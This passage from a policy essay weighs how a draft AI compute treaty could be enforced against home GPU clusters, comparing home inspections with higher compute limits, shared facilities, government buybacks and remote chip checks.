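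The objection's conclusion is that a single garage isn't worth all this. Here the two sides disagree about AI more than about privacy. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and a few thousand mistaken visits would seem a minor harm compared with a risk of that size. But their argument supports home inspections only if garages add noticeably to the risk. By the treaty's method of calculation, 50 RTX 4090s would need almost two years to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP, even if slow connections between the cards caused no delay. The objection succeeds for someone who isn't already convinced that such a run is dangerous.

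### Alternatives to entry

The simplest way to avoid inspecting homes is to set the limit above what a house can run. A 200-amp connection, which is common in newer American homes, can supply about 38 kilowatts continuously. That is enough for 85 RTX 4090s (28 H100-equivalents) if the owner uses no electricity for anything else. With Nvidia's more efficient B200s, it could power about 86 H100-equivalents. A limit of 100 H100-equivalents would therefore exclude practically every home for now, without a special exemption for homes.

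The drawback of a limit equivalent to 100 H100s is that this many chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months, compared with two years for 16. Such a limit would also allow a small warehouse with 290 RTX 4090s. It would have to rise as chips become more efficient, even if better training methods were a reason to lower it.

Owners could instead move their cards to a shared facility, as the draft treaty proposes. An inspector could then visit the facility under its contract with the owners, without entering anyone's home. This would suit a developer who rents out computing power anyway, but not a gamer, who would notice the network delay, or anyone who doesn't want the facility's staff to know what the cards are doing. The owners who took part would mostly be those with nothing to hide. American data centres recently charged roughly $180 a month per kilowatt, so space for the garage's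 50 cards would cost about $4,000 a month before electricity. Nvidia would also have to waive its ban on gaming cards in data centres.

A government could also buy the cards. Compensation makes a ban fairer, and the US Constitution may require it if the government takes the hardware. The price is difficult to set. If it is below the market price, owners will sell to each other instead, and after the price rises of 2026 an offer could be out of date within months. If it is too high, people will buy cards to sell to the government. It would also be hard to tell what share of the cards a buyback had collected. New Zealand bought back about 56,000 newly banned guns in 2019, but earlier estimates of how many existed ranged from 55,000 to 240,000, so nobody could say whether it had collected nearly all of them or only a quarter.

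Remote checks would disturb owners least, and Scher and colleagues expect tamper-resistant controls inside chips to reduce the number of inspections. But the gaming cards people already own lack the necessary circuits, and offline cards can't be checked remotely. Location checks are also too imprecise to show whether 50 cards are in one garage or in 50 different homes, though they could show that a card was still in the country. The agency could look for cards that share an internet connection, but that would mean collecting data about individual households again, and an owner could hide the connection with a cheap privacy service.
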